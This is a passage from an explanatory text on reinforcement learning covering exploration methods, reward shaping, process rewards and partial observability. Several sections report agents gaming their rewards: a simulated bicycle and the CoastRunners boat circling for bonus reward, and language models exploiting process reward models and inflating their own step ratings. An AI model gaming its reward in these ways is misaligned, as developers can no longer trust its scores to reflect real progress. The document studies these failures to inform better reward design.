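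An agent can instead be rewarded for improvement in its predictions rather than for prediction error. Predictions of television static never improve, so static would earn no reward. According to Burda and colleagues, measuring improvement takes a lot of computation and is hard to do at scale. Bonuses that require less computation work only if most of what is new in an environment is also learnable.

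### Returning before exploring

*Go-Explore* (2019) identifies two further problems with novelty bonuses. The first, detachment, occurs when an agent explores part of one corridor, uses up the bonus there, and leaves to explore another. Once it has exhausted the second corridor, no bonus remains to lead it back to where it left the first. The second, derailment, occurs when the agent's random exploratory moves break the long, exact sequence needed to return to a distant state. If 5% of moves go wrong and each error is fatal, the agent completes a 100-move route only 0.6% of the time.

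Go-Explore separates the return from the exploration:

1. The algorithm keeps an archive of the states the agent has reached and the moves that led to them.
2. It picks a state from the archive, favoring states that seem promising, for example because the agent has rarely visited them.
3. The agent returns to that state without exploring on the way.
4. It explores from there, in the original version by making random moves.
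5. The algorithm adds new states to the archive and replaces a stored route if it has found one with a higher score.

In the combination lock, every correct choice adds a position to the archive, and the next attempt can start from there. An agent that always returns to the farthest position needs two random choices per position on average, or 40 in total.

Go-Explore works only if the agent can return to states it has already reached. A program can do this in a simulator by restoring a saved state, which is impossible in a real building. *First return, then explore* (2020) also describes a version in which the agent learns a policy for returning, which removes the need to restore states but gives the agent more to learn. Go-Explore also groups similar states into cells so that the archive doesn't store every slightly different screen, and the designer must decide which states count as similar.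 If the cells are too coarse, being in a room with the key may fall into the same cell as being there without it.

*Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (Kim and Hwang, 2025) adapts the idea to language-model agents that play text adventures. In *Zork I*, the vocabulary of 697 words allows about 160 trillion five-word commands, far too many to explore at random. The agent uses a language model to pick states worth returning to from the best attempts so far. For example, if several attempts reach a cellar and then fail against a troll, the cellar may be a good place to restart. The agent makes several attempts from the chosen state, and the model compares them to identify which actions helped. With 1,000 moves per game, this did about as well as the best reinforcement learning methods, which needed 100 to 800 times as many. The comparison somewhat favors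 the language model, because *Zork I* is an old and well-documented game that may be in its training data.

### Varying the strategy instead of the action

Unlike the agent in the lock, a language-model agent doesn't act at random. Its problem is that its attempts at a task tend to be similar. People usually vary them by raising the sampling temperature, which spreads the probability more evenly over the possible tokens. Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration*, found that this often changes only unimportant details. For instance, an agent operating a phone taps the same button in slightly different places.

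The method prompts the model to write a short strategy before each action. It samples the strategy at a high temperature and everything after it at a lower one, so that the agent tries different plans but carries out each one carefully. After a failed attempt, the prompt for the next try sometimes includes the model's old strategies, with an instruction to criticize them and propose something different. It sometimes also includes a strategy that worked. GRPO then trains the model on the resulting attempts with the usual reward for success.

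In one task, the agent had to save a note as a .txt file, which required opening a menu next to the filename. Among 16 actions sampled in the ordinary way, every tap landed around the filename. Sampling with strategies spread the taps over the dialog box, and one opened the menu.

The researchers also measured whether training let the agent solve new tasks or only made it more reliable on tasks it could already solve occasionally. On a set of hard programming problems, the untrained 4-billion-parameter model solved 69% at least once in 2,048 attempts. Strategy-guided exploration exceeded that figure with a success rate of 73% per attempt, while the best of the other training methods reached 64%. One of those other methods, which gave the model a bonus based on random network distillation, made the output more varied but did worse than plain GRPO. Szot and colleagues argue that different tokens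 often lead to the same outcome, so rewarding unusual tokens doesn't necessarily make an agent try anything new.

The agent also exceeded the untrained model's ceiling in a household simulation, but not in the phone tasks or in a set of tasks that required calling apps. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts on average has an 81% chance of failing 2,048 times in a row, so that many failures don't prove that a model can't solve a problem. The results on unseen tasks are easier to interpret. Strategy-guided exploration did better than GRPO in all four settings, with success rates of 29% against 22% in programming and 37% against 22% on the phone.

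The method requires a model that can generate useful alternatives. An agent with 600 million parameters still scored close to zero on the hardest problems, with or without strategies.

### Treating a failure as a success at something else

Hindsight experience replay, which Andrychowicz and co-workers introduced in 2017, changes what the agent learns from past attempts, whereas the methods above change what it tries. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* describes hindsight replay as relabeling failed attempts as successes at alternative goals.

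Consider a corridor of ten cells numbered 0 to 9. The agent starts in cell 0 and receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal cell, which is an input to its policy. Its goal is cell 9, but after moving from 0 to 1 to 2 to 3, it runs out of time. The reward is zero and ordinary Q-learning learns nothing. Hindsight experience replay stores the attempt a second time with cell 3 as the goal. Under that label the last move earned a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9 and a learning rate of 1, replaying the attempt from the end backwards gives these estimates:

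| Move | Value if the goal is cell 9 | Value if the goal is cell 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Right from cell 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Right from cell 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Right from cell 0 | 0 | 0.81 |

If the algorithm stored its estimates in a table, those for cell 9 would stay at zero however many attempts it relabeled. The method helps because a neural network takes the goal as an input and can generalize across goals. If moving right leads to cells 2, 3 and 5, the network will probably also give moving right a higher value when the goal is cell 9. The agent then gets farther, and its later failures provide examples of reaching cells 6 and 7.

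The designers must therefore be able to describe what a failed attempt achieved as a goal of the same kind as the original. This is easy when the goal is a location. It's harder for a failed bug fix, because the altered code may not correspond to any request a person would make. Learning to reach the substitute goals must also help the agent learn to reach the real one. In the combination lock, an agent that gets as far as position 5 can learn to reach position 5 again, but the attempt contains no information about which choice leads to position 6.

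Relabeling works more naturally with Q-learning than with policy-gradient methods. Q-learning can update its estimates from a move regardless of the agent's goal at the time. A policy-gradient method assumes that the rollouts came from the policy it is updating, but a policy aiming for cell 3 would have chosen different moves from one aiming for cell 9.

### Starting with easier tasks

A trainer who controls the lock can make it easy by starting the agent in the last position, where it succeeds half the time. Once the agent has learned that choice, the trainer moves the start back by one position, so the agent again has only one new choice to learn. A sequence of gradually harder tasks like this is called a curriculum.

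*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* compares this approach with methods that change the training algorithm. The researchers used a star-graph puzzle with ten branches of length ten. Their model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct (1.5 billion parameters), never solved it at the start. All four methods they tried ended with a success rate of zero.

The first was Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. As expected, it had no gradient, because every attempt in every group failed.

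VinePPO assigns credit to each step of a solution separately, which should give a denser signal, but it gave none because every completion failed. It generates three completions from the point before a step and three from the point after it, and credits the step with the change in success rate, which was always zero.

Progress Rewards makes the same comparison but has another model, the prover, write the completions, and then adds the result to the ordinary reward. A prover based on the starting model also failed every time, so the researchers substituted two stronger provers, which could solve about 65% and 85% of the hard puzzles. About half of the steps received some credit with the first prover, and about 60% with the second. Even so, the model being trained never solved a puzzle, and its answers often degenerated into repeated words or characters. The researchers believe the provers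 differed too much from the model, so the model couldn't necessarily build on a step that helped a prover. They didn't test this explanation separately.

The fourth method, best-of-N-aware fine-tuning, rewards the model if at least one of several attempts succeeds, which should encourage variety. Its formula puts large weights on failed attempts when failure is nearly certain, so training pushed the model hard away from everything it wrote but not toward anything better. Its answers again turned into repeated characters. A stronger KL penalty kept the training stable but produced no successes.

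The researchers ruled out some simpler explanations. They trained VinePPO and Progress Rewards for about five times as long as the other two methods, because their iterations were slower. They also ran all four methods on graphs with three branches of length three, which the model could solve about 20% of the time before training. All four learned this task, and VinePPO needed fewer iterations than Dr. GRPO. So finer credit assignment sped up learning once there were some successes to learn from.

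Changing the training data worked on the hard puzzle. The researchers mixed in an equal number of graphs with five branches of length five and trained with plain Dr. GRPO. The model then solved around 85% of the large graphs. A model trained only on the five-by-five graphs solved about 65% of the large ones, so most of the skill carried over without training on the large graphs.

Two other mixtures failed. With graphs of only two branches, the model often checked two branches and then answered, which isn't enough when there are ten. With five branches of length two, it could read the answer directly from the list of connections, and it never learned to follow a branch to the end and turn back. In both cases the average training reward leveled off near 0.5, because the model solved the easy half of the data and none of the hard half.

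An easier task therefore has to be solvable and also require the skill that the hard task needs. It may be difficult to tell in advance which tasks qualify, but the researchers avoided having to choose by mixing all three kinds of easier graph with the hard ones in equal parts. The model learned all four kinds, though this approach spends computation on easy tasks that don't help with the hard one.

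These results come from one small model and one puzzle, and the researchers leave open whether the findings extend to math or programming. The puzzle is unusually convenient because a program can generate it at any difficulty. But the software agent got better at its hardest bugs while also training on easier ones, which suggests that something similar can happen in realistic work. Developers have used curricula in several large projects, including agents for *StarCraft II*, *Dota 2* and *Minecraft*, but Sullivan (2025), in *Applying Policy Gradient Methods to Open-Ended Domains*, notes that systematic studies are limited and rarely go beyond toy environments.

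### Borrowing part of a solution

When a model fails at one problem, its solutions to other problems may still help. *XRPO* (Bamba, Fang and colleagues, 2026) collects the correct answers that a model produces during training. If every attempt at a problem fails, the method adds similar problems from the collection to the prompt, along with their solutions. In a preliminary test with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, worked examples helped the model solve 15 to 20% of the problems it had previously always failed. The method needs no outside help, but the model must already have solved something similar.

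Getting help from a stronger model removes that condition. The simplest way is to have the stronger model solve the whole task and train the agent to imitate the solution. When attempts are long, this takes a lot of computation, and much of the solution covers steps the agent could have managed on its own. The solution also passes through situations the agent would never have reached by itself.

Hou and colleagues developed SPLICE to borrow only the part that the agent is missing. Their method leaves ordinary GRPO in place for groups that contain both successes and failures, and treats all-fail groups as follows:

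1. It picks one of the failed attempts at random. A stronger model with 122 billion parameters reads the attempt and the test results, and selects a point from which to start again.
2. The method restores the environment to that point, and the stronger model writes three alternative segments. In the standard setting, each can be up to 30% as long as an average attempt.
3. After each segment, the agent being trained takes over and tries to finish the task three times.
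4. The share of these attempts that succeed is the segment's score. The method discards segments that score zero and trains the agent to imitate the others, with more weight on those that score higher.

For example, after the agent failed to repair the division-by-zero bug, the stronger model went back to the end of turn 20, before the agent had changed any library code. It wrote three segments, and the agent tried to complete the repair three times from each. The agent never succeeded from the first segment, succeeded once from the second, and succeeded all three times from the third. SPLICE discarded the first segment and gave the other two weights of 0.12 and 0.88. The second segment only investigated the fault further, but it kept some weight because it had once led to a correct repair.

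The researchers tested SPLICE with the two agents and two kinds of task from their GRPO experiments. They also tested two ways of using complete solutions from the same stronger model. In one, the agent imitates complete solutions first and then trains with GRPO. In the other, ReLIFT, it requests a complete solution during training whenever a group fails. The table gives the percentage of benchmark tasks solved, averaged over three training runs:

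| | Software bugs, 8B agent | Software bugs, 9B agent | Research questions, 8B agent | Research questions, 9B agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.2 | 53.2 | 16.4 | 42.5 |
| GRPO | 15.9 | 58.4 | 20.2 | 46.2 |
| ReLIFT | 19.7 | 59.1 | 23.5 | 47.6 |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 24.4 | 59.9 | 26.7 | 49.4 |
| SPLICE | 25.7 | 61.2 | 29.3 | 50.7 |

The software bugs come from SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of the SWE-bench problems. SPLICE improved on GRPO by 9.8 percentage points for the weaker agent and by 2.8 points for the stronger one, which had fewer failures to repair. Its lead over imitation followed by GRPO is less certain, because on the software bugs it was 1.3 points for both agents, and single runs typically varied by about that much. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that help from a stronger model is useful, but weaker evidence that agents learn more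 from short segments than from complete solutions.

With its short segments, SPLICE used 17.5% fewer turns of the stronger model than ReLIFT. It also found a successful attempt for only 31% of the tasks on which it used the stronger model, compared with 55% for ReLIFT. Yet after training with SPLICE, the 8-billion-parameter agent could solve 18.9% of the training bugs it had initially failed to solve, compared with 15.9% with ReLIFT and 8.1% with GRPO alone. The researchers argue that a long solution from another model takes the agent through situations it wouldn't normally reach. In an additional test that supports this explanation, the stronger model finished the attempts itself and the agent imitated both the segments and those endings. The benchmark result fell from 25.7% to 22.3%.

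Checking whether the segments led to a success also mattered. When the agent imitated a single untested segment, the result was 21.2%. Who did the testing mattered much less. When the stronger model completed the attempts but the agent still imitated only the segments, the result was 26.2%, and the stronger model used four times as many turns. This is some evidence against the explanation proposed for the failure of Progress Rewards, that a helper's judgments are useless to a weaker model. However, the two experiments differ in many ways, including that SPLICE gives the agent a segment to copy, while Progress Rewards only scores what the agent has already written.

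SPLICE requires an environment that the trainer can restore to an earlier point and an agent that can sometimes finish the task with help. It also requires a model that is better at the task than the agent, which a developer may not have when training its most capable model.

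## Adding intermediate rewards, and how agents exploit them

When designers have no easier tasks or stronger model to draw on, they can instead add a shaping reward, which is an extra reward for intermediate progress, such as moving closer to a goal. The agent trains on R + F, where R is the task's own reward and F is the shaping reward. Designers use shaping rewards to speed up learning. The agents in the laser grid, for example, succeeded easily once each crossing earned a reward.

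### A bonus for every step in the right direction

Suppose the designer of the five-cell column adds a reward of 1 for every step down, towards the goal, and nothing for a step up. Entering the goal still earns its own reward of 1. With γ = 0.9, an agent that goes straight down from cell 1 gets rewards of 1, 1 and 2, for a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 2 = 3.52. An agent that goes back and forth between cells 1 and 2 forever gets 1 on every second step, for a return of 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26. The agent therefore gets a higher return by never reaching the goal.

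This is true even in cell 3, one step from the goal, where finishing earns 2 but turning back and pacing up and down earns 4.74. The designer could fix this by raising the goal's own reward above 3.74, or above about 49 if γ were 0.99, but without discounting no finite reward would be enough.

Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998, when they trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but didn't penalize it for driving away. According to their account, quoted in Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), the agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around the starting point. It earned reward on the part of each lap that took it closer to the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

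The other well-known case is an agent that OpenAI trained on *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game. It went around in circles collecting bonus tokens because, as the website Brain Drip explains, this earned more reward than finishing the race. Learning worked in both cases, since the agents found behavior that earned a lot of the reward they were given. A better learning algorithm would probably just have made the circling more efficient.

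### Potential-based shaping

The designer can remove the incentive to circle by making a step away from the goal cost as much as a step towards it earns. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a general rule. Each state s gets a number Φ(s) (phi), called its potential, which is higher for states that seem closer to success. A move from s to s′ then earns the shaping reward

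F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

To see why this is safe, consider an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_N. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds up the discounted shaping rewards:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it again. The same happens at every later state, so the sum collapses like a telescope and only the potentials of the first and last states remain. If the last state has a potential of zero, then

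shaped return = original return − Φ(s₀)

The agent can't influence where it starts, so shaping changes the return of every policy from a given starting state by the same amount. The ranking of policies therefore stays the same. If an episode never ends, γᴺ shrinks towards zero, so the last term disappears anyway.

In the column, the designer might give cells 1, 2 and 3 potentials of 1, 2 and 3, and both end cells a potential of 0. The returns from cell 1 are then as follows:

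| Route from cell 1 | Goal reward only | With +1 for each step down | With potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 0.81 | 3.52 | −0.19 |
| Down, up, then down to the goal | 0.66 | 3.85 | −0.34 |
| Between cells 1 and 2 forever | 0 | 5.26 | −1 |

The simple bonus reverses the order of the three routes. Potential-based shaping subtracts 1 from each original return and leaves the order alone.

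According to *Calculus on MDPs* (2022), Ng and colleagues also showed that this is the only kind of added reward that preserves the best policies whatever the transition probabilities are. Other bonuses can still be harmless in a particular environment. For example, a bonus of 0.01 for each step down wouldn't make the agent in the column turn back, but the designer has to know the environment to be sure.

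The rule allows any potential, but a good one makes learning much faster. The ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy, which is 0.81, 0.9 and 1 in the column. Every correct move then earns exactly 0 in total and every wrong move earns a negative amount, such as −0.17 for going up from cell 2, so an agent could choose correctly by looking one step ahead. A designer who knew these values would already have solved the task, so in practice the potential is an estimate. Klassen describes a grid from the original experiments in which every step gives a reward of −1 and a move goes in the intended direction at least 80% of the time. Dividing the remaining distance by 0.8 gives a rough estimate of the steps left, and the negative of that number serves as the potential.

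*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that a Q-learning agent that receives potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one that receives no shaping rewards but starts with the potentials as its Q-value estimates. This kind of shaping is therefore equivalent to giving the agent better initial estimates.

### Conditions, and what the guarantee leaves out

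The potential has to be zero wherever an episode ends. Grześ gives an example with two final states. Entering the first earns 0 and entering the second earns 100, but the designer has mistakenly given them potentials of 1,000 and 10. With γ = 0.9, the agent gets 900 for entering the worthless state and 109 for entering the good one. Setting both potentials to zero restores the original difference of 100. Cancelling the shaping reward on the final move isn't enough, because the same error can occur one move earlier.

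This condition also applies when a time limit ends the episode. Otherwise, an agent that ran out of time just before the goal would keep the reward for getting close. The state where time ran out needs a potential of zero only in that episode.

The proof above also assumes a fixed potential. If the potential changes during training, the terms cancel only if the agent loses the same amount on leaving a state as it gained on arriving. For example, if the potential of cell 2 rises from 2 to 5 while the agent is there, and the algorithm adds 2 on arrival but subtracts 5 on departure, the terms don't cancel. Devlin and Kudenko extended the rule in 2012 to potentials that depend on time, and Grześ notes that these also need to be zero at the end of the episode.

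In *Learning to Shape Rewards Using a Game of Two Partners*, Mguni, Jafferjee and colleagues (2023) point out that learning a shaping reward during training keeps changing the agent's reward function, which can prevent it from settling on a policy, and that early versions of the shaping reward can be misleading. In their method, a second agent learns in which states to add shaping rewards for the first and receives a fixed penalty each time it switches them on. The added rewards cancel over an episode, much as they do in potential-based shaping, and the researchers prove that they don't change the best policy for the task.

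Even when all the conditions hold, the guarantee covers only which policy is best, and the agent may learn a different one. Suppose the designer of the column uses the negative of the distance to the goal as the potential, so that cells 1, 2 and 3 have −3, −2 and −1 and the end cells still have 0. Going up from cell 1, into the wrong end cell, earns 0 + 3 = 3. Going down earns only 0.9 × (−2) + 3 = 1.2 at first, but continuing to the goal brings the return to 3.81, so the best policy is still to go down. However, an agent that starts with estimates of zero, tries each move from cell 1 once and then always takes the one with the higher estimate will go up every time.

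These potentials are the earlier ones minus 4. With the earlier ones, the correct values are all negative, so estimates of zero are too high. Trying a move eventually lowers the estimate for that move, so the agent tries others until it finds the best route. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show more generally that the benefit of potential-based shaping depends on the agent's initial estimates and the task's own rewards, and derive how shifting the potential by a constant can increase that benefit.

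Potential-based shaping also cannot fix a bad reward. It preserves the best policy under the original reward, even if that policy is an exploit.

### How experts design rewards by trial and error

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, and 92% said they had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error. The researchers then watched 30 people trained in the field, mostly PhD students, spend an hour designing rewards for a small grid world.

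The grid has food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Its task is to avoid hunger for as many of 200 steps as possible. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings, and a reward for each of four conditions: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. Almost all of them (97%) added shaping, even though a reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise would have expressed the task exactly, and all the available algorithms could learn from it.

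The researchers calculated the best policy for each submitted reward function and checked whether it did as well on the real task as the best policy for the simple reward. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the reward functions passed, but only 47% passed when the two were in opposite corners.

One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty, and 1 for neither. The best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and drink indefinitely. Most steps there earn 0.3, while an agent that leaves for the food may become thirsty on the way and receive −1 at every step until it returns to the water. The participant had ranked the conditions by how good they seemed, as 83% of participants did. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time, which the designer of the +1 bonus in the column also overlooked.

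Participants also tended to fit their rewards to one algorithm. Of the 22 who tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had earlier tried one that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. For example, one participant abandoned a reward function that produced about 138,000 hunger-free steps over training with a version of Q-learning and submitted one that produced about 1,000. The researchers ran these tests with standard settings instead of the participants' own, so the 68% measures how poorly the submitted rewards transferred, and those rewards may have worked well for the participants who chose them.

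Booth and colleagues found the same sensitivity in a larger test without participants. They trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by the results. The rankings at γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 had a correlation of only 0.07, so a function's rank at one setting gave almost no information about its rank at the other. All of these experiments used one kind of grid world, and professional developers with more than an hour might do better. But most real reward functions are harder to design than one with four numbers.

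### Rewards for steps of reasoning

When a language model solves a math problem, its reward usually depends only on the final answer. A process reward model is a neural network that also scores each step of the solution. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the reward for a step as the logarithm of the estimated probability that the step is correct.

In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,000 wrong solutions and found that 88% contained at least one correct step before the first error. This correct beginning averaged 34% of the solution. Their method uses a process reward model only to find the first error. A correct solution earns 1, and a wrong one earns a smaller reward at the end of its correct beginning. A group of solutions that are all wrong can therefore still produce a gradient. The smaller reward is the same however many correct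 steps come before the error, so the model can't increase it by adding trivial steps.

In theory, rewarding correct steps exponentially reduces the number of attempts needed to learn. Liu and colleagues consider a tree with H layers of steps in which correct paths are rare. They prove that learning from the final answer alone takes at least on the order of 2ᴴ/H attempts, while learning with their reward takes at most on the order of H, ignoring logarithmic factors. For H = 20, these expressions come to about 52,000 and 20. As in the combination lock, a reward for each correct choice lets the agent solve one position at a time. The reduction depends on the rewarded steps being correct.

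On math benchmarks, Liu and colleagues report that their method consistently did better than training on final answers alone and than earlier methods with process reward models. They also tested whether the correct beginnings were useful in themselves. On 8 of 30 competition problems, the model failed in all 32 attempts but succeeded at least once when it continued from the correct beginning of a failed attempt. However, it made 32 attempts from each beginning, or up to 1,024 per problem. A model with a 0.5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has an 85% chance of failing 32 times in a row and a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 attempts, so the extra attempts could explain part of this result.

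*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) describes a wide range of step rewards, none of which helped any of three model sizes on two datasets. The researchers divided the reasoning into steps in several ways and scored the steps using a language model, fixed rules or entropy-based measures. Even when a score seemed plausible, it was specific to one kind of task, such as linear algebra or logical inference. Denser signals also failed on the hard star-graph puzzle.

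Even accurate scores can create a bad incentive if training adds them up. If each step earns its estimated probability of being correct, ten steps at 0.9 earn 9 and 20 steps at 0.6 earn 12, so the model gains by padding its solution with doubtful steps. Adding the logarithms of the probabilities reverses the incentive. Ten steps at 0.9 earn −1.05 and a single step at 0.5 earns −0.69, so the model gains by putting everything into one step. A potential-based version would remove both incentives, because each step would earn only the change in the score and the changes would cancel over the whole solution.

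*Stop Summation* (2025) reports a model that learned to write its whole solution as a single step because the baseline penalized solutions with more steps. The paper proposes valuing a step by the lowest score that follows it, instead of the sum of those scores, so that 20 steps at 0.6 count as 0.6. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, considers this a substantial improvement, but warns that every added shaping reward gives the policy something new to exploit. The step scores also need to be combined with a check on the final answer, and the balance between the two matters. When *Stop Summation* doubled the step rewards in a run that combined them, training collapsed at step 365.

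Taking the lowest score doesn't help if the process reward model misjudges the steps. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition math problems, using only process reward models' scores as the reward. The scores rose above 0.9, but the model solved fewer than 4% of the problems. The researchers attribute 43% of the increase in reward to changes in style.

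The researchers used two process reward models, and the trained model exploited each differently. When they scored a solution by Skywork's rating of its last step, the model learned to write elaborate but flawed reasoning. When they used Qwen's lowest rating of any step, the model learned to write very little, since a solution with almost no content contains few errors. In a separate test, Qwen's scores mostly stayed high when the researchers paired solutions with unrelated questions. The training setup was harsher than usual because no part of the reward depended on the final answer. Such a small model would probably have solved few of these problems anyway, so the experiment is evidence that the reward can rise without any real improvement, but not that step rewards ruin a capable model.

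*Utilizing and Calibrating Hindsight Process Rewards via Reinforcement with Mutual Information Self-Evaluation* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports an exploit that occurred even though the reward for real progress was kept. The agent, a language model with 8 billion parameters, had to cook a meal in a text-based game. After each attempt, the model rated each of its actions as useful or not, and these ratings became additional rewards. The model rated 81% of its uses of "inventory", a command that only lists what the agent is carrying, as useful. During training, the command's share of all actions rose from 8.5% to 24.3%.

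The researchers then added a reward for keeping the share of positive ratings close to the share of the task that the agent had completed. This reduced the use of the command to 14.3%:

| | Task completion on unseen games |
|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2% |
| PPO with the game's rewards only | 24.5% |
| PPO with self-ratings added | 25.6% |
| PPO with self-ratings and the reward for accurate ratings | 28.9% |

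The agent that kept checking its inventory still did slightly better than the one without self-ratings. An exploited shaping reward can therefore still help, because its useful information may outweigh the wasted actions. Completion fell to 19.0% when Yao and colleagues used random ratings, and to 0.2% when they reversed the original ratings.

### Learning the task before the full reward

An agent can also get stuck when the full reward describes the task well. Robots often have to complete a task while using little energy or moving smoothly, so designers add penalties for wasted energy or jerky movement. For example, an agent with two motors might lose reward equal to the strength of each motor's action. If an untrained agent sets both at random between −1 and 1, it loses 1 per step on average. It can avoid this loss immediately by standing still, but earning the task reward requires coordinated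 movement that it hasn't learned yet. Standing still is then a local optimum, meaning that small changes to the policy lower the return even though a very different policy would earn more.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (Freitag, Ceder and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by introducing the reward in two stages. The agent first trains only on the terms that help it learn the task. Once its policy is good at choosing actions that it estimates to have high value, the algorithm switches to the full reward. By then, the agent can do the task and would lose the task reward if it stopped moving. The algorithm stores both versions of the reward for every step, so it can reuse experience from the first stage in the second.

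The researchers tested the method on 15 simulated control tasks, with a penalty for large actions and four runs per setting. It almost always did as well as or better than training on the full reward from the start. The difference was largest on tasks where the penalty interfered with learning. When the task was to make a simulated cheetah run, for example, the agent trained on the full reward from the start sometimes didn't learn to run and got most of its reward from the penalty term. The method made little difference on tasks that require only small actions, such as balancing a pole, or on tasks that the agent couldn't learn even without the penalty.

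Freitag and colleagues also tested a mobile robot that earned 100 for reaching a goal, a small reward for progress along a planned path, and further rewards for smooth driving, the right speed and staying near the path. These further rewards ranged from −1 to 1. If they had only been penalties, the agent might have learned to crash immediately to end the episode and stop the losses. The two-stage agents consistently did better on all the measures. The researchers call their progress reward potential-based, but it omits the factor γ, so its terms don't cancel exactly with discounting.

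Staged rewards help only if the designer can separate the task from the other things they want from the agent, and if the best policy under the full reward is the intended one. In the column with a bonus for every step down, an agent could first learn to reach the goal from the task reward alone. But once the bonus was added, further training would teach it to turn back in cell 3.

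## When the agent cannot see the full state

An agent can have a well-designed reward and still fail because it can't tell what situation it is in. The agent in the column of cells always observed its position, but most agents observe only part of the state. A robot's camera shows one side of one room, and a language model that fixes software observes only the files it has opened.

The standard model of problems where the agent cannot see the full state is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It adds a set of observations to the states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards of an ordinary Markov decision process. In state s, the agent receives observation o with probability ω(o | s) instead of seeing the state itself. Several states can produce the same observation, so the best action can depend on everything the agent has seen and done so far.

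### Hidden states and random events

In *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty using deterministic reinforcement learning*, Barfuss and Mann (2021) distinguish uncertainty about what will happen from uncertainty about what is already the case. The roll of a fair die is uncertain in the first sense, and nothing an agent observes before the throw helps it predict the result. A face-down card already has a value, which earlier observations can help the agent predict. The chance that the card is an ace is 7.7% for an agent that has seen no other cards, and 2% for one that has seen three aces from the same deck.

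Remembering past observations, or giving up some reward to make a new one, can help an agent work out a hidden state such as the value of a face-down card. Neither helps it predict the roll of a fair die. An ordinary Markov decision process can include dice rolls because its transitions can be random, but it assumes that the agent sees the full current state.

### Two states that look the same

Aliasing occurs when two states produce the same observation but require different actions. Barfuss and Mann study a small example adapted from Singh and co-workers (1994). An agent in one of two rooms can choose Left or Right. Each action takes it to the room of that name, or keeps it there if it is already in that room. Changing rooms earns a reward of 1 and staying earns −1. An agent that can see which room it is in changes rooms at every step and earns 1 each time.

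Now suppose the rooms look identical. A memoryless policy, which uses only the present observation, must choose Left with the same probability p in both rooms. It then changes rooms on a fraction 2p(1 − p) of its steps, so its average reward is 4p(1 − p) − 1. This is highest at p = 1/2, where it equals 0, while always choosing the same action earns −1. But an agent that remembers its last action can identify its room, because that action determined which room it is in. It can alternate and earn 1 at every step after the first. If the rewards were 1,000 and −1,000, the best memoryless policy would still average 0 and the agent with memory would earn 1,000 per step, so the gap has no upper limit.

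A fully observed problem always has an optimal policy that never randomizes, and Q-learning normally settles on one, which causes trouble in the identical rooms. In Barfuss and Mann's simulations, an agent that explored very little swung between almost always choosing Left and almost always choosing Right, and earned about −1 throughout. The simulations assume unlimited experience between updates, which makes such swings more likely than in practice. When the same agent could use its last action as an input, it learned to alternate within two updates.

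A little memory also helped in a less artificial task. An agent had to find the goal in a grid of 11 cells but could sense only whether there was a wall to its east or west. Without memory, it earned roughly a tenth as much reward as an agent that knew its cell. Remembering either its last action or its previous observation closed about half of the gap.

### Belief states and the tiger problem

An agent that knows how its environment works can do better than storing a few past observations. It can keep a belief state, which is a probability distribution over the possible hidden states, given everything observed so far. Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Machines*, give the standard rule for updating the belief b after action a and observation o:

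b′(s′) ∝ ω(o | s′) Σ p(s, a, s′) b(s)

The sum runs over all states s, and p(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The sum gives the probability of each state s′ before the new observation is taken into account. Multiplying by ω(o | s′) then gives more weight to the states in which that observation is likely. The symbol ∝ means the agent finally divides the results by their total, so that they add up to 1.

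The tiger problem, a standard example from the 1990s, is small enough to work by hand. A tiger is behind one of two doors, with equal probability. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, and opening the other gives +10. The agent can also listen, for a reward of −1. When it listens, it hears a growl from the correct side 85% of the time.

Suppose it hears a growl on the left. Listening doesn't move the tiger, so the update multiplies 0.5 by 0.85 for the left door and by 0.15 for the right door. The results are 0.425 and 0.075, and dividing by their total gives a belief of 0.85 that the tiger is on the left. If the agent opens the right-hand door now, it can expect 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. After a second growl on the left, the belief is 0.7225 / (0.7225 + 0.0225) = 0.97, and the expected reward for opening becomes positive:

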